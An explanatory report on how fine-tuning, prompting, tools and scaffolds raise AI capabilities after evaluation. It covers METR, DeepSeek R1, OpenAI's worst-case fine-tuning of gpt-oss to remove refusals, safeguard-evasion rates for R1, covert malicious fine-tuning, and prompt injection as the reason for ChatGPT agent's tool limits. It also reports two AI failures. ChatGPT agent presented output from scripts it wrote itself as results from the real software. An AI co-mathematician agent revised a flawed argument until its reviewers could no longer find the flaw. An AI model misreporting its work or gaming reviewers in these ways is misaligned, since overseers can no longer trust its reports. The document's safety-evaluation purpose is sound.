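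An assessor who had tested only the pretrained GPT-4 would have recorded a 5% success rate and later seen a system succeed more than seven times as often. With the June release, the recorded rate would have been 30% and the later rise about a quarter. METR concludes that assessors should fine-tune a model to follow instructions and act as a basic agent before evaluating it. It also concludes, more tentatively, that dramatic gains are hard to get after competent fine-tuning of this kind.

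Competent training is hard to define, however, because developers keep getting better at it. OLMoE is an openly released model that its developers had already trained to follow instructions. Interconnects describes how they raised its average score on their own tests from 35 to 48 in a second version, without redoing most of the pretraining. This gain is larger in points than METR's, although the tests were different and the developers had full access to the model.

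### What reasoning training added to DeepSeek's model

DeepSeek's work shows how much a new training method can add. In December 2024 the company released V3, a general model already trained with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. R1 followed in January 2025. Guo and colleagues trained R1 from V3-Base, the pretrained model behind V3, although people often describe R1 as V3 with reasoning training added. The two finished models therefore come from training the same pretrained weights in different ways.

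| Benchmark | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces (programming contests; share of human competitors beaten) | 58.7% | 96.3% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 36.2% | 65.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (very hard science questions) | 59.1% | 71.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software faults) | 42.0% | 49.2% |
| MMLU (academic subjects, multiple choice) | 88.5% | 90.8% |
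| IF-Eval (following instructions about format) | 86.1% | 83.3% |

The score on competition mathematics doubled, while instruction following got slightly worse. The score on fixing real software faults improved only a little, because DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on these tasks, where checking each attempt takes a long time. DeepSeek expected to do more in its next version.

R1 might have scored well because its training text included the AIME problems or something like them. Guo and colleagues removed passages that overlapped with the test questions, but they admit this cannot catch paraphrases. A better check is the 2025 competition, which took place after training. R1 solved 75% of those problems and V3 solved 22%, so the large gain was real. Some of the gain comes from R1's much longer answers.

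DeepSeek developed R1 in several stages. First it applied reinforcement learning directly to V3-Base, which raised the score on AIME 2024 from 15.6% to 77.9%. The resulting model, R1-Zero, gave answers that were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese partway through. DeepSeek then used R1-Zero's outputs to prepare a few thousand readable examples and started again from V3-Base. It fine-tuned the model on those examples, applied reinforcement learning, ran the large supervised stage and finished with more reinforcement learning.

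Some scores fell during training. After training on the first readable examples, the new model solved only 59.0% of the AIME problems, well below R1-Zero, and it did not overtake R1-Zero until near the end. Adding software engineering examples in the supervised stage raised the score on a practical coding benchmark from 25.6% to 44.8% but raised the AIME score only a little. An assessor who tested one of the intermediate versions could have misjudged what the same weights would do after a few more days of training.

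The added training took 147,000 chip-hours, which Guo and colleagues price at $294,000 by assuming a rent of $2 an hour. That includes R1-Zero and the preparation of the supervised examples. It excludes salaries and appears to leave out the preliminary experiments on a smaller model, which used a different type of chip. Epoch AI reported an estimate of $1 million, about three times as high. Epoch's figures also imply that pretraining cost around $5 million, of which $294,000 would be about 6%.

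This complicates METR's conclusion. V3 was well trained by the standards of December 2024, and an assessor who had fine-tuned it further with familiar methods might reasonably have expected small gains. Within weeks, DeepSeek used the same pretrained weights to build a model that scored twice as high in competition mathematics. OpenAI's o1 was already available, so an assessor could have guessed that such a gain was possible, but would have needed DeepSeek's method to measure it. METR's result is probably a fair guide to how much known techniques can still add to a well-trained model, but it is a poor guide to the gains from the next technique.

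DeepSeek also applied the method to other companies' models. It distilled R1's reasoning into six Qwen and Llama models by training them on the roughly 800,000 examples from R1's supervised stage, without reinforcement learning. One of them, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which Meta had already fine-tuned and released as a finished model, solved 70.0% of the AIME 2024 problems after distillation. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% after distillation, compared with 47.0% when DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to it directly.

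A small certified model can therefore gain a good deal from a stronger model that did not exist when the small one was assessed. The gain can be uneven across subjects. The smallest distilled model, with 1.5 billion parameters, beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on the AIME problems (28.9% to 9.3%) but trailed it on the science questions of GPQA Diamond (33.8% to 49.9%).

### Testing the worst case before a release

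METR and DeepSeek were trying to make useful models, but someone who wants to cause harm would train for different things. Before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out what such a person could achieve. Its model card, *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), argues that a rigorous assessment of an open release should cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model, including fine-tuning.

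Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make the larger gpt-oss model as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, relevant data and perhaps several million dollars' worth of computation, but who could not build a model of this quality from scratch. They used OpenAI's own best reinforcement learning in place of that attacker's methods.

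OpenAI rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing general ability. It also trained the model to answer biology questions with a web browser and to do security exercises with a computer terminal. It did not release the resulting models.

The comparison models were OpenAI's closed reasoning model o3 and three open models from Chinese companies (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking). OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" capability threshold in both fields. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. For the biology tests, OpenAI used a version of o3 that does not refuse, to approximate what an attacker could get from it by evading its safeguards.

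The training raised many biology scores substantially, partly because the model became more capable and partly because it stopped refusing. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored about zero because it declined to answer, while the modified model exceeded the approximate score of human experts. The modified model remained below experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though OpenAI had made training data specifically for that weakness. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four benchmarks and lower on the other three. On separate tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser.

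The gains in cybersecurity were much smaller. On professional-level contest problems, the improvement was within the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, every model, including o3, scored zero without hints. The released model had never refused these tasks, so the training had no refusals to remove, and browsing seldom helped. Most failures had little to do with security. The model lost time on slow commands, misused its tools or abandoned promising approaches. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to act as an agent, so Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that further training aimed at security did little. METR saw the same pattern with GPT-4.

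OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the modified model did not reach the High threshold in either field. OpenAI released the weights, expecting them to add little to what attackers could already use, because some existing open model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most of the biology evaluations.

The study is a much more serious test than asking the released model dangerous questions and counting refusals, but it doesn't establish an upper limit on the gains from further training. Its scaffolds were simple and its training data was fairly small. OpenAI had filtered some hazardous material out of the pretraining text, and the study did not test the effect of an attacker training the model on that material. Doing so might not bring an easy gain. OpenAI had also roughly halved several of the biology data sets in pretraining, yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini,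 a similar OpenAI model that had the full amount.

OpenAI did not give the other open models in its comparison the same malicious training, so it probably underestimated how dangerous they could be. This makes gpt-oss look more exceptional than it was, so the error is on the side of caution. However, Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that if each release is judged against what is already available, a series of small increases could together carry open models past a dangerous threshold.

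Open models have advanced a good deal since then. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the non-profit SaferAI placed GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, only a few months behind leading closed models on cyber and biological tasks. The model refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks, so an attacker would have had no refusals to remove for those tasks. In a government test of a simulated network attack, Kimi K3, a newer open model, completed 17 steps on average and GLM-5.2 completed 11, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The leading American models averaged 28.5.

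Those steps come from a different exercise than OpenAI's simulated networks, so they can't be compared with the scores there. They do suggest that the general clumsiness that held gpt-oss back in 2025 hinders newer open models much less. Even if malicious training still adds only a few points, it would now add them to a much more capable model. Showing that OpenAI's reassuring result holds for these models would therefore require repeating the work on their weights.

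### Hosted fine-tuning and released weights

A customer of a hosted fine-tuning service sends training data to the provider and gets access to a modified model, but the weights stay on the provider's computers. The provider can restrict the training method, reject suspicious data, test the modified model and withdraw it later. METR faced such a restriction in its GPT-4 experiment and thought full access to the weights might have produced substantially stronger results.

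A customer may be able to get past these controls by disguising harmful training data as innocent. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites research on this problem, which is known as covert malicious fine-tuning. But a provider that discovers the deception can still shut the model down.

Once a developer has released the weights, it has none of these controls. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) assumes an attacker who chooses the data, the objective and the number of training steps, and wants a model that complies with harmful requests and still works well. The developer's only defences are those it builds into the weights before release. It can try to make compliance hard to train, or to make such training also ruin the model's general ability. The paper examines why these defences erode as training continues, and the attacker can keep training for as long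 as they can pay for it.

Safeguards outside the model also do not carry over when its weights are released. DeepSeek's own service checks conversations for risky keywords and sends suspicious ones to V3 for review. Guo and colleagues tested R1 with and without this system, using prompts written to evade a model's safety training. With the system, 4.3% of R1's responses were unsafe. Without it, the figures were 85.9% for R1 and 36.4% for V3. Someone who downloads R1 can run it without the review system, and would then have a model that reasons better than V3 and is easier to misuse.

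A provider can require a new assessment before anyone uses a fine-tuned version, although it may not want to pay for one each time. For released weights, the assessment before release is the last one that can prevent publication. It has to allow for training methods that nobody has invented yet, but OpenAI could test gpt-oss only with the best methods it had in 2025.

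## Better prompts and access to tools

Unlike fine-tuning, a better prompt needs no access to the weights, so every customer can use a new prompting method on the day somebody publishes it. A prompt can change the answer because the model calculates each token from all the text before it.

### How a prompt changes the result

One method is to put a few solved problems in the prompt before the one to be solved. These worked examples show the model what kind of task it has been given and what form the answer should take. They affect the model's answers only within that conversation.

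A prompt can also get the model to reason in steps. A language model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token, so it can do little work on a hard problem if it has to answer at once. If it writes out the intermediate steps, it can read each one while working on the next. A user can prompt it to do this by giving examples that include the reasoning, or just by adding "Let's think step by step". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the user has to write new examples for each kind of task.

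Finally, a program can search for a good prompt automatically. Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, write the goal as

$$p^* = \arg\min_{p} \sum_{(x,y)} \ell\big(f(x;\theta,p),\,y\big)$$

Here $x$ is a question, $y$ is the right answer, $f$ is the model's answer and $\ell$ measures the error. The search changes the prompt $p$ but not the weights $\theta$. In many versions, a second model proposes new instructions, sometimes after reading the first model's mistakes. The search scores each proposal on a set of practice questions, keeps the best and repeats.

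The search may settle on a prompt that happens to suit the practice questions, so the tester has to check it on new ones. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, searched for prompts for two small OpenAI models. The average gain was 7.9 percentage points on the questions they used to check prompts during development, but only 5.2 on new questions. In one case, 17 answers changed between right and wrong, but the overall score changed by only one question. An assessor looking for a dangerous ability should therefore check which tasks the model solves with a new prompt, as well as how many.

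### Medprompt on GPT-4 and o1-preview

In 2023, Microsoft researchers wanted to know whether careful prompting could make a general model as good at medical questions as models specially trained for them. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, combined several methods into one they called Medprompt. Their main test was MedQA, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Medprompt works like this:

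1. GPT-4 writes out its reasoning and an answer for each question in a separate training set. The program discards every attempt with a wrong answer and stores the rest.
2. For each exam question, the program finds the five stored questions closest to it in meaning.
3. It puts those five into the prompt, with GPT-4's own reasoning, followed by the exam question.
4. GPT-4 answers five times, with the answer options in a different order each time, and the program submits the most common answer.

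GPT-4 scored 90.2% with Medprompt, compared with 81.4% in an earlier study that used five fixed examples. Nori and colleagues estimate that the written reasoning added 3.4 points and that the worked examples and the shuffled voting added 2.2 points each, though these figures depend on the order in which they added the parts. With everything else the same, GPT-4 scored 86.9% when the examples used its own reasoning and 83.8% when they used reasoning written by clinicians.

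To check whether they had unintentionally tuned Medprompt to the test questions, the researchers set aside a fifth of each data set until the end. Across nine medical data sets, GPT-4 with Medprompt did slightly better on the questions they had set aside (91.3%) than on the others (90.6%). Medprompt also helped on nursing exams and in subjects such as law, accounting and electrical engineering, where GPT-4 scored an average of 7.3 points higher with it than when simply asked the question.

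However, the follow-up study, *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024), reports that the 81.4% came from the first release of GPT-4 and the 90.2% from GPT-4 Turbo, a later version. Some of the 8.8-point rise may therefore come from changes to the weights.

The follow-up tested the same ideas on o1-preview, an early release of o1. With a plain prompt, o1-preview scored 96.0% on MedQA. It also scored 98.2% on a Japanese medical licensing exam held after its training data ended, so it had not simply memorised the answers. Adding five worked examples significantly lowered its MedQA score. A longer prompt describing the task in detail helped slightly, and voting over several attempts helped on every benchmark.

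At 96%, there was little room for a better prompt to help, especially as some MedQA questions have wrong or ambiguous official answers. This may explain why the detailed prompt added so little, but it can't explain why the examples made results worse. However, o1-preview wrote more reasoning and generally scored higher when the researchers told it to take as long as it needed than when they told it to hurry.

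Medprompt could add several points to GPT-4's score, so a tester who asked only plain questions would have underestimated the model. OpenAI then trained o1 to reason in steps without being asked, so a plain test of o1-preview already included much of that gain.

### What prompting still adds

Most later measurements support the finding that prompting adds less to models trained to reason, although many of them are small. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models from 2024, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems. Mathstral's developer had trained it specifically for mathematical reasoning, and Qwen2.5's developer had reported improvements in reasoning. Llama 3.1 had no special training of this kind.

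| Model | Problem only | With "Let's think step by step" | Best score with worked examples written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral | 83.8% | 86.1% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 88.6% | 90.9% | 87.6% |
| Llama 3.1 | 67.3% | 81.4% | 80.3% |

Asking the models to think step by step added 14 points to Llama's score but only about 2 to each of the others. Worked examples raised Llama's score and lowered the other two. Pushkin and colleagues suggest that the examples distract a model that already reasons well by making it imitate an unfamiliar style. Mathstral's developer got the model's official score of 77.1% using worked examples, 9 points below what it could score with one simple sentence of instruction.

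The grading method can also lower a model's score. With one worked example in the prompt, Qwen2.5 scored 3.0% when a program looked for the answer in the example's format, and 86.9% when the testers asked it to restate its answer as a single number. An assessor who saw only the 3.0% might have concluded that the model couldn't do the mathematics.

Salah and Muneer (2026), in *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models*, tested a more recent reasoning model, Grok-4.1, on 39 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. They varied the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of tokens is. With reasoning switched on, asking the model to solve the problem step by step changed the score by between −7.7 and +7.7 points, depending on the temperature. But 7.7 points is only three problems, and they ran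 each problem once per setting, so these changes could easily be chance. Switching on reasoning mode had a far larger effect, raising the score from 9% or less to more than 50%.

Automatic search can still find large gains for models without this training. *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling* (2026) reports that one search method guided by GPT-5 raised GPT-4.1's scores on three reasoning tasks by 7.5 to 14.4 points. The evidence is weaker for newer models. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) reports no statistically significant gain from prompt search for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. The largest change, from 37% to 45%, was a difference of about four of the 49 cases, so the study could have missed a real gain of several points.

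Lesort and colleagues tried six search methods on eight models, using chess puzzles. Scores improved for some combinations of method and model, and stayed the same or got worse for others. Meta's Muse Spark gave an illegal move in 9% of its answers, even though the prompt listed the legal moves. Some of these errors may have been badly formatted answers, so a clearer instruction about format could have raised the score without improving the model's play.

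The benefits of some popular prompts may never have been very general. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) repeated the step-by-step experiments on several older models and found a gain of at most 2.78 points, which was not significant. Knowledge at Wharton reports that telling six models to act as experts did not consistently improve their accuracy.

On questions with short, checkable answers, rewording the prompt now probably adds a few points to a reasoning model's score. The gain is much less clear on long tasks, where a prompt can also supply knowledge that the model lacks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a simulated attack on an online retailer's network. No model completed it when given only the goal, or the goal and a rough plan. When the prompt included part of the solution code, three models completed it reliably.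 In that case, the person who wrote the code supplied much of the missing ability.

### How a tool call works

A tool can supply missing ability without an expert having to put it in the prompt. Suppose that a user asks for the product of 48,217 and 6,593, and the system includes a calculator:

1. The scaffold gives the model a description of the calculator and the format for using it, along with the user's question.
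2. The model writes a request, such as `multiply(48217, 6593)`.
3. The scaffold runs the calculator, adds the result, 317894681, to the text and calls the model again.
4. The model reads the result and writes its answer.

The same procedure works for a search engine or a laboratory robot, so a customer can connect a tool that did not exist when the assessor tested the model.

A search engine supplies facts that the model never learned, including facts published after the assessment, so a system with web access may become more capable even if nobody changes its model, prompt or scaffold. Code execution lets the system do exact calculations, which a model working alone often gets wrong, and repeat an operation thousands of times. Other tools let the system act, for example by sending email from a user's account or by operating chemistry robots like those in the survey by Davidson and colleagues.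 Unlike a search tool, which can at worst lead to a bad answer, these tools can cause harm directly.

A model cannot always use the tools it is given. SecureBio, the non-profit that also tested gpt-oss, asked ChatGPT agent to generate protein sequences with specialist design software. The agent could not install or run the software, so it wrote its own substitute scripts and presented their output as the real tool's results.

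To measure what a tool adds, a tester should run the same model on the same questions with and without the tool. But web access can still distort the score, because the model may find a benchmark's answers online. After OpenAI removed more of these cases from a test of laboratory protocols, o3's score with browsing fell below the 43% the company had published earlier. A real task has no answer key to find, so that part of the gain would not carry over. On unpublished questions about practical laboratory knowledge, which had no answer key online, OpenAI still saw "some uplift from browsing".

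Browsing can also make a score look too low. ChatGPT agent scored 91.4% on a test of short factual questions, compared with 95.4% for o3 with browsing. OpenAI checked by hand and found cases where the agent's more thorough research had turned up possible errors in the official answers.

### Why OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High

OpenAI published its assessment of ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025. The agent runs on a new model from the same family as o3. It can research a question over many steps, operate websites through a browser, run code in a terminal and read a user's files in services such as Google Drive.

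OpenAI treated the launch as High in biology and chemistry. Fortune (2025) reported that this was the first OpenAI product with that classification, and took it to mean that the model had reached the threshold. But OpenAI described the classification as a precaution and said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

OpenAI had placed o3 below the High threshold, but it now described its previous models as "already on the cusp" of High. The change of classification therefore reflected a small improvement near the threshold. OpenAI was concerned that small improvements could add up, and Wallace and colleagues later had the same concern about open models.

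On 350 questions about fixing problems in virology experiments, the agent scored no higher than earlier models. It had the best score of any model at finding errors in laboratory protocols, but scored below the median human expert. SecureBio found that the agent performed at roughly o3's level on tasks where searching and comparing many sources helped little, and better on tasks where this helped a lot.

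SecureBio's clearest example was a set of ten very hard biology questions that required a thorough literature search. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. This probably overstates the difference, because SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong. On 15 hard virology questions chosen in a similar way, the agent failed just as o3 had.

An accident during SecureBio's testing also suggests that the tools mattered. Partway through, the agent apparently changed and began to answer after one short reasoning step, without its usual long series of searches and code. It then scored lower than o3 on two other sets of biology questions. This is weak evidence, because each set had only ten questions and the agent lost reasoning time as well as tool use.

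To separate the effect of the tools from that of the new model's training, OpenAI would have needed to test both models with and without the same tools. Its cybersecurity tests came close to this. With browsing switched off and the same kind of command-line tools available, the agent did about as well as o3 on hacking exercises, so the further training seems to have added little there. OpenAI published no equally clean comparison for biology. Web search was not new either, and the agent and o3 with browsing both scored above 20% in every category of a test on creating biological threats.

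Most of the agent's measured advantage over o3 in biology probably came from its tools and from training that made it better at using them. These results don't show how much each contributed. The advantage was small compared with what o3 could already do, and OpenAI's caution near the threshold contributed at least as much to the new classification as the advantage did. The following month, OpenAI also treated its reasoning model gpt-5-thinking as High, again without definitive evidence.

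OpenAI released the agent with limits on its tools. The terminal could download only images and certain data sets, and the agent could not use ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI set these limits to stop malicious instructions hidden in web pages from making the agent leak data, and said it might revisit both. If it relaxed them, the same weights would run in a system with more freedom to act than the one it launched.

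## Scaffolds that organise the model's work

Most useful tasks take many steps, and even a model with good tools can lose track of what it has done, repeat a failed approach or stop too early. A better scaffold may prevent some of these failures. The 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues had few estimates for scaffolds, but researchers have since compared many models in two or more scaffolds. The reported differences range from undetectable to more than 40 percentage points.

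### From a simple loop to many agents

The simplest scaffold is a loop that runs each command the model writes and returns the output. To fix a bug, the model might search for the failing function, edit a file and run the program's tests, reading the output of each command before sending the next.

METR's ReAct scaffold and Codex, OpenAI's coding product, are both loops of this kind, although Codex has a more sophisticated tool for editing files. The loop needs very little code. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compared the source code of eleven coding scaffolds. The smallest, mini-SWE-agent, had about 100 lines and a single tool, a command line.

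A plain loop sends the model the whole history again at every step, and a long history can exceed what the model can read at once. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran the open model Qwen3.8-27B on 45 hard software faults in mini-SWE-agent, which never shortens the history, and 11 attempts ended because the history no longer fitted. A scaffold can avoid this by dropping the oldest messages, but then the model loses whatever it learned from them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, instead replaces a long history with a summary, which developers call compaction. Some scaffolds also have a memory outside the history, such as Codex, where the model can keep notes from one session to the next.

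Planning usually means asking the model to write a to-do list and work through it, as Claude Code and Codex do for long tasks. A list can keep the model on track, but it can also keep it from changing a poor approach. In one of METR's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan in Claude Code, identified its solution as poor at the fourth step, and submitted it without going back.

A subagent is a separate run of a model with its own history. Claude Code's main loop can start one to search a large program. The subagent may read dozens of files, but it returns only its findings to the main loop, so the main history stays short.

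METR's Triframe scaffold uses extra model calls to choose each action. One call suggests a strategy, several parallel calls propose actions, and several more compare the proposals. The scaffold then carries out only the highest-rated action. METR's 2024 experiment with GPT-4 used a similar method.

Google's AI co-mathematician, a system for research mathematics, combines most of these ideas. A coordinating agent divides a problem into lines of work. Each line has its own coordinator, which can start agents to write code or search the literature. An agent cannot mark its code as finished until the tests pass and a reviewing agent accepts it, and several reviewers have to approve each final report. These checks are meant to stop the system from claiming success too early, but *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes a rare failure in which an agent cannot repair a flawed argument and keeps revising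 it until the reviewers can no longer find the flaw.

### Large differences between scaffolds

In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected published cases in which the scaffold made a large difference. In one case, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of difficult repairs to large programs. That 9.5-point gain is about twice the 4.9-point gap between the best and worst of six leading models in the standard scaffold. However, these figures come from Morph's public leaderboard, not a controlled experiment. The two scaffolds differ in many ways, and the comparison can't show which differences mattered.

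ARC Prize's two results for GPT-6 Astra make a better comparison because ARC Prize ran both harnesses itself, on the same games. It also varied the reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, harness with OpenAI's features | Cost, standard harness (nearest $100) | Cost, harness with OpenAI's features (nearest $100) |
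|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The two harnesses had their best scores at different settings, but the gap between them was large at every setting. Where both solved the same game at the same setting, the one with OpenAI's features also used 49% fewer tokens.

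In July, OpenAI had studied GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores on the same benchmark and explained how this can happen. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

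Better handling of the history may matter at least as much as keeping the reasoning. GPT-6 Astra's score rose by more than 60 points even with reasoning effort set to none, when the model presumably had little private reasoning to keep. Better history handling could account for most of that gain, but ARC Prize tested the two features only together.

OpenAI argues that a test should use the same settings as its products, since it trains its models to work with them. ARC Prize prefers a minimal interface that is the same for every company, and thinks a truly general AI should solve the games through it. Both positions are reasonable, because ARC Prize wants to compare models and OpenAI wants to show what its system can do. For a safety assessment, OpenAI's argument seems stronger, since people will use the model with those settings.

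Comparing scores from different harnesses can mislead. Many reports compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%, from a different harness, with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrected this comparison, which TNW had also published. In the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored about 55 points more than GPT-5.6 Sol, a bigger difference than the 37 points between GPT-6 Astra's best scores in the two harnesses.

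The AI co-mathematician also did much better than Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it is mainly built on. Epoch AI tested it on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, and entered the questions itself so that Google's developers never saw them. The system solved 23 of the 48 problems (48%), compared with 19% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It solved three problems that no system had solved before, and failed on two that others had solved.

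This is the least equal comparison of the three. Epoch AI's usual harness gives the model a Python interpreter and a strict token limit. The AI co-mathematician had its own tools, up to 48 hours for each problem and no token limit. It could also call Deep Think, another Google reasoning system, which may account for some of its ability. But on 100 of Google's unpublished problems, it also clearly outscored a single call to Deep Think, so Deep Think alone doesn't explain the result. Some of the gain came from being able to work differently. For a problem about geometric tilings, the system turned the question into a logic puzzle and solved it with specialist software, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Deep Think attempted a much harder theoretical argument.

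### Comparisons that find little difference

METR's main measure of ability is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. METR normally measures it with the ReAct or Triframe scaffold, and some readers suspected that commercial products would do much better. In a February 2026 note, METR compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with its earlier ReAct results, and GPT-5 in Codex with its earlier Triframe results.

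METR used the bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws the data at random and recalculates the result, to see how much the results depended on the particular tasks. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what chance would give, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant, so METR found no sign that the commercial products were better. With GPT-5, METR's own scaffold, Triframe, may have had a small advantage.

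METR looked for problems that could have lowered the products' results. It read transcripts of tasks on which they did badly, and corrected the scores of right answers that the scoring program had rejected for stray spaces or line breaks. It also worried that Claude Opus 4.5 had too few tokens in Claude Code, but raising the limit from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the preliminary result. The products could still have done somewhat better with more suitable prompts. GPT-5 often ended its work in Codex by offering to do more for a user who wasn't there. METR also notes that OpenAI's GPT-5-Codex model might suit Codex much better than GPT-5 does, but it doubts that switching would more than double the time horizon.

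Liu and Han compare the effect of changing the scaffold with the effect of running the same scaffold again. A model rarely produces the same text twice, so some outcomes change even when the tester changes nothing. Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and the open-source coding product OpenCode, and repeated at least one run for every model. All seven attempted the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults, and four also attempted about 445 of the remaining tasks.

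Changing the scaffold typically altered the outcome on 13% of the hard tasks, and so did rerunning the same scaffold. Changing the model altered the outcome on 26%. When only one scaffold solved a task in the first run, it was usually not the only one to solve it in the second.

The larger set of tasks allowed more precise estimates. Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across the four models, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2, even though Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step and mini-SWE-agent about 800. For individual models, Liu and Han could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of the twelve comparisons between scaffolds.

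The scaffold often had a bigger effect on cost than on the number of tasks solved. With the model GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost about three times as much as OpenCode per hard task solved, but did not solve detectably more of them.

Their study has limits too. They had only 45 hard tasks, so they would have detected a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. They tested only one model thoroughly outside software repair. They also ran every test offline, because in early tests with web access the DeepSeek and Qwen models found the official repair online in 71% of attempts. This was necessary for a fair test, but it means the results exclude any benefit a scaffold might give through better use of the web.

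### Why the results disagree

How much a better scaffold helps depends largely on whether the weaker one lacks something the model needs. ARC Prize's standard harness removed GPT-6 Astra's earlier reasoning, and the model's score rose greatly when that reasoning was restored. mini-SWE-agent is just as simple, but it provides a command line, which is enough to read, edit and test a program, so a more elaborate scaffold has little to add. Zhang and colleagues cite a comparison in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% on a small set of software faults in a scaffold designed for such work and 34% in a general-purpose one.

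Unequal token use explains part of the AI co-mathematician's advantage, but it can't explain scaffold gains in general. GPT-6 Astra scored higher with fewer tokens, and the extra tokens Claude Code used with GLM-5.3-Flash brought little or no improvement.

Adapting a scaffold to a benchmark can matter even more. Liu and Han cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. That difference reflects the connection more than the scaffold. Developers who report a gain for their own scaffold have usually connected it properly to the benchmark, but may not have done the same for rival scaffolds.

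Some of the reported differences are probably due to chance. When Liu and Han first ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second run, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant gap. Someone who had seen only that run could have reported the gap as an effect of the scaffold. Averaged over both runs, it was 1.8 points and not significant.

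The best scaffold depends on the model. In Liu and Han's tests with Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other scaffolds, apparently in part because it did not prompt the model to continue when a long reply was cut off. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent.

Two other studies found the same dependence, but they disagree about which scaffold suits which model. *SciWorkBench* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) ran four models in both Claude Code and Codex on 98 scientific tasks. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ran ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 office, software and other general tasks. Kimi K3, an open Chinese model, scored 6.6 points higher in Claude Code than in Codex on the scientific tasks, but 5.1 points lower on the general ones. *Harness-Bench* ran each combination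 only once, so part of the disagreement may be chance. But an assessor probably can't rely on one scaffold being the best for a model on every kind of task.

Choosing a scaffold for each model may make little difference to the average score. Yao and colleagues used some of their tasks to choose the best scaffold for each model, then tested those choices on the rest. Compared with using a single scaffold for every model, this changed the average score by no more than 0.14 points, but it increased the share of tasks completed in full by about 2.6 points.

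For ordinary software tasks, replacing one competent scaffold with another probably adds a few points at most. A gain of 10 points or more is a reason to check whether the first scaffold lacked something, whether the second had more resources, and whether anyone repeated the test.

### Programs that rewrite their own scaffold

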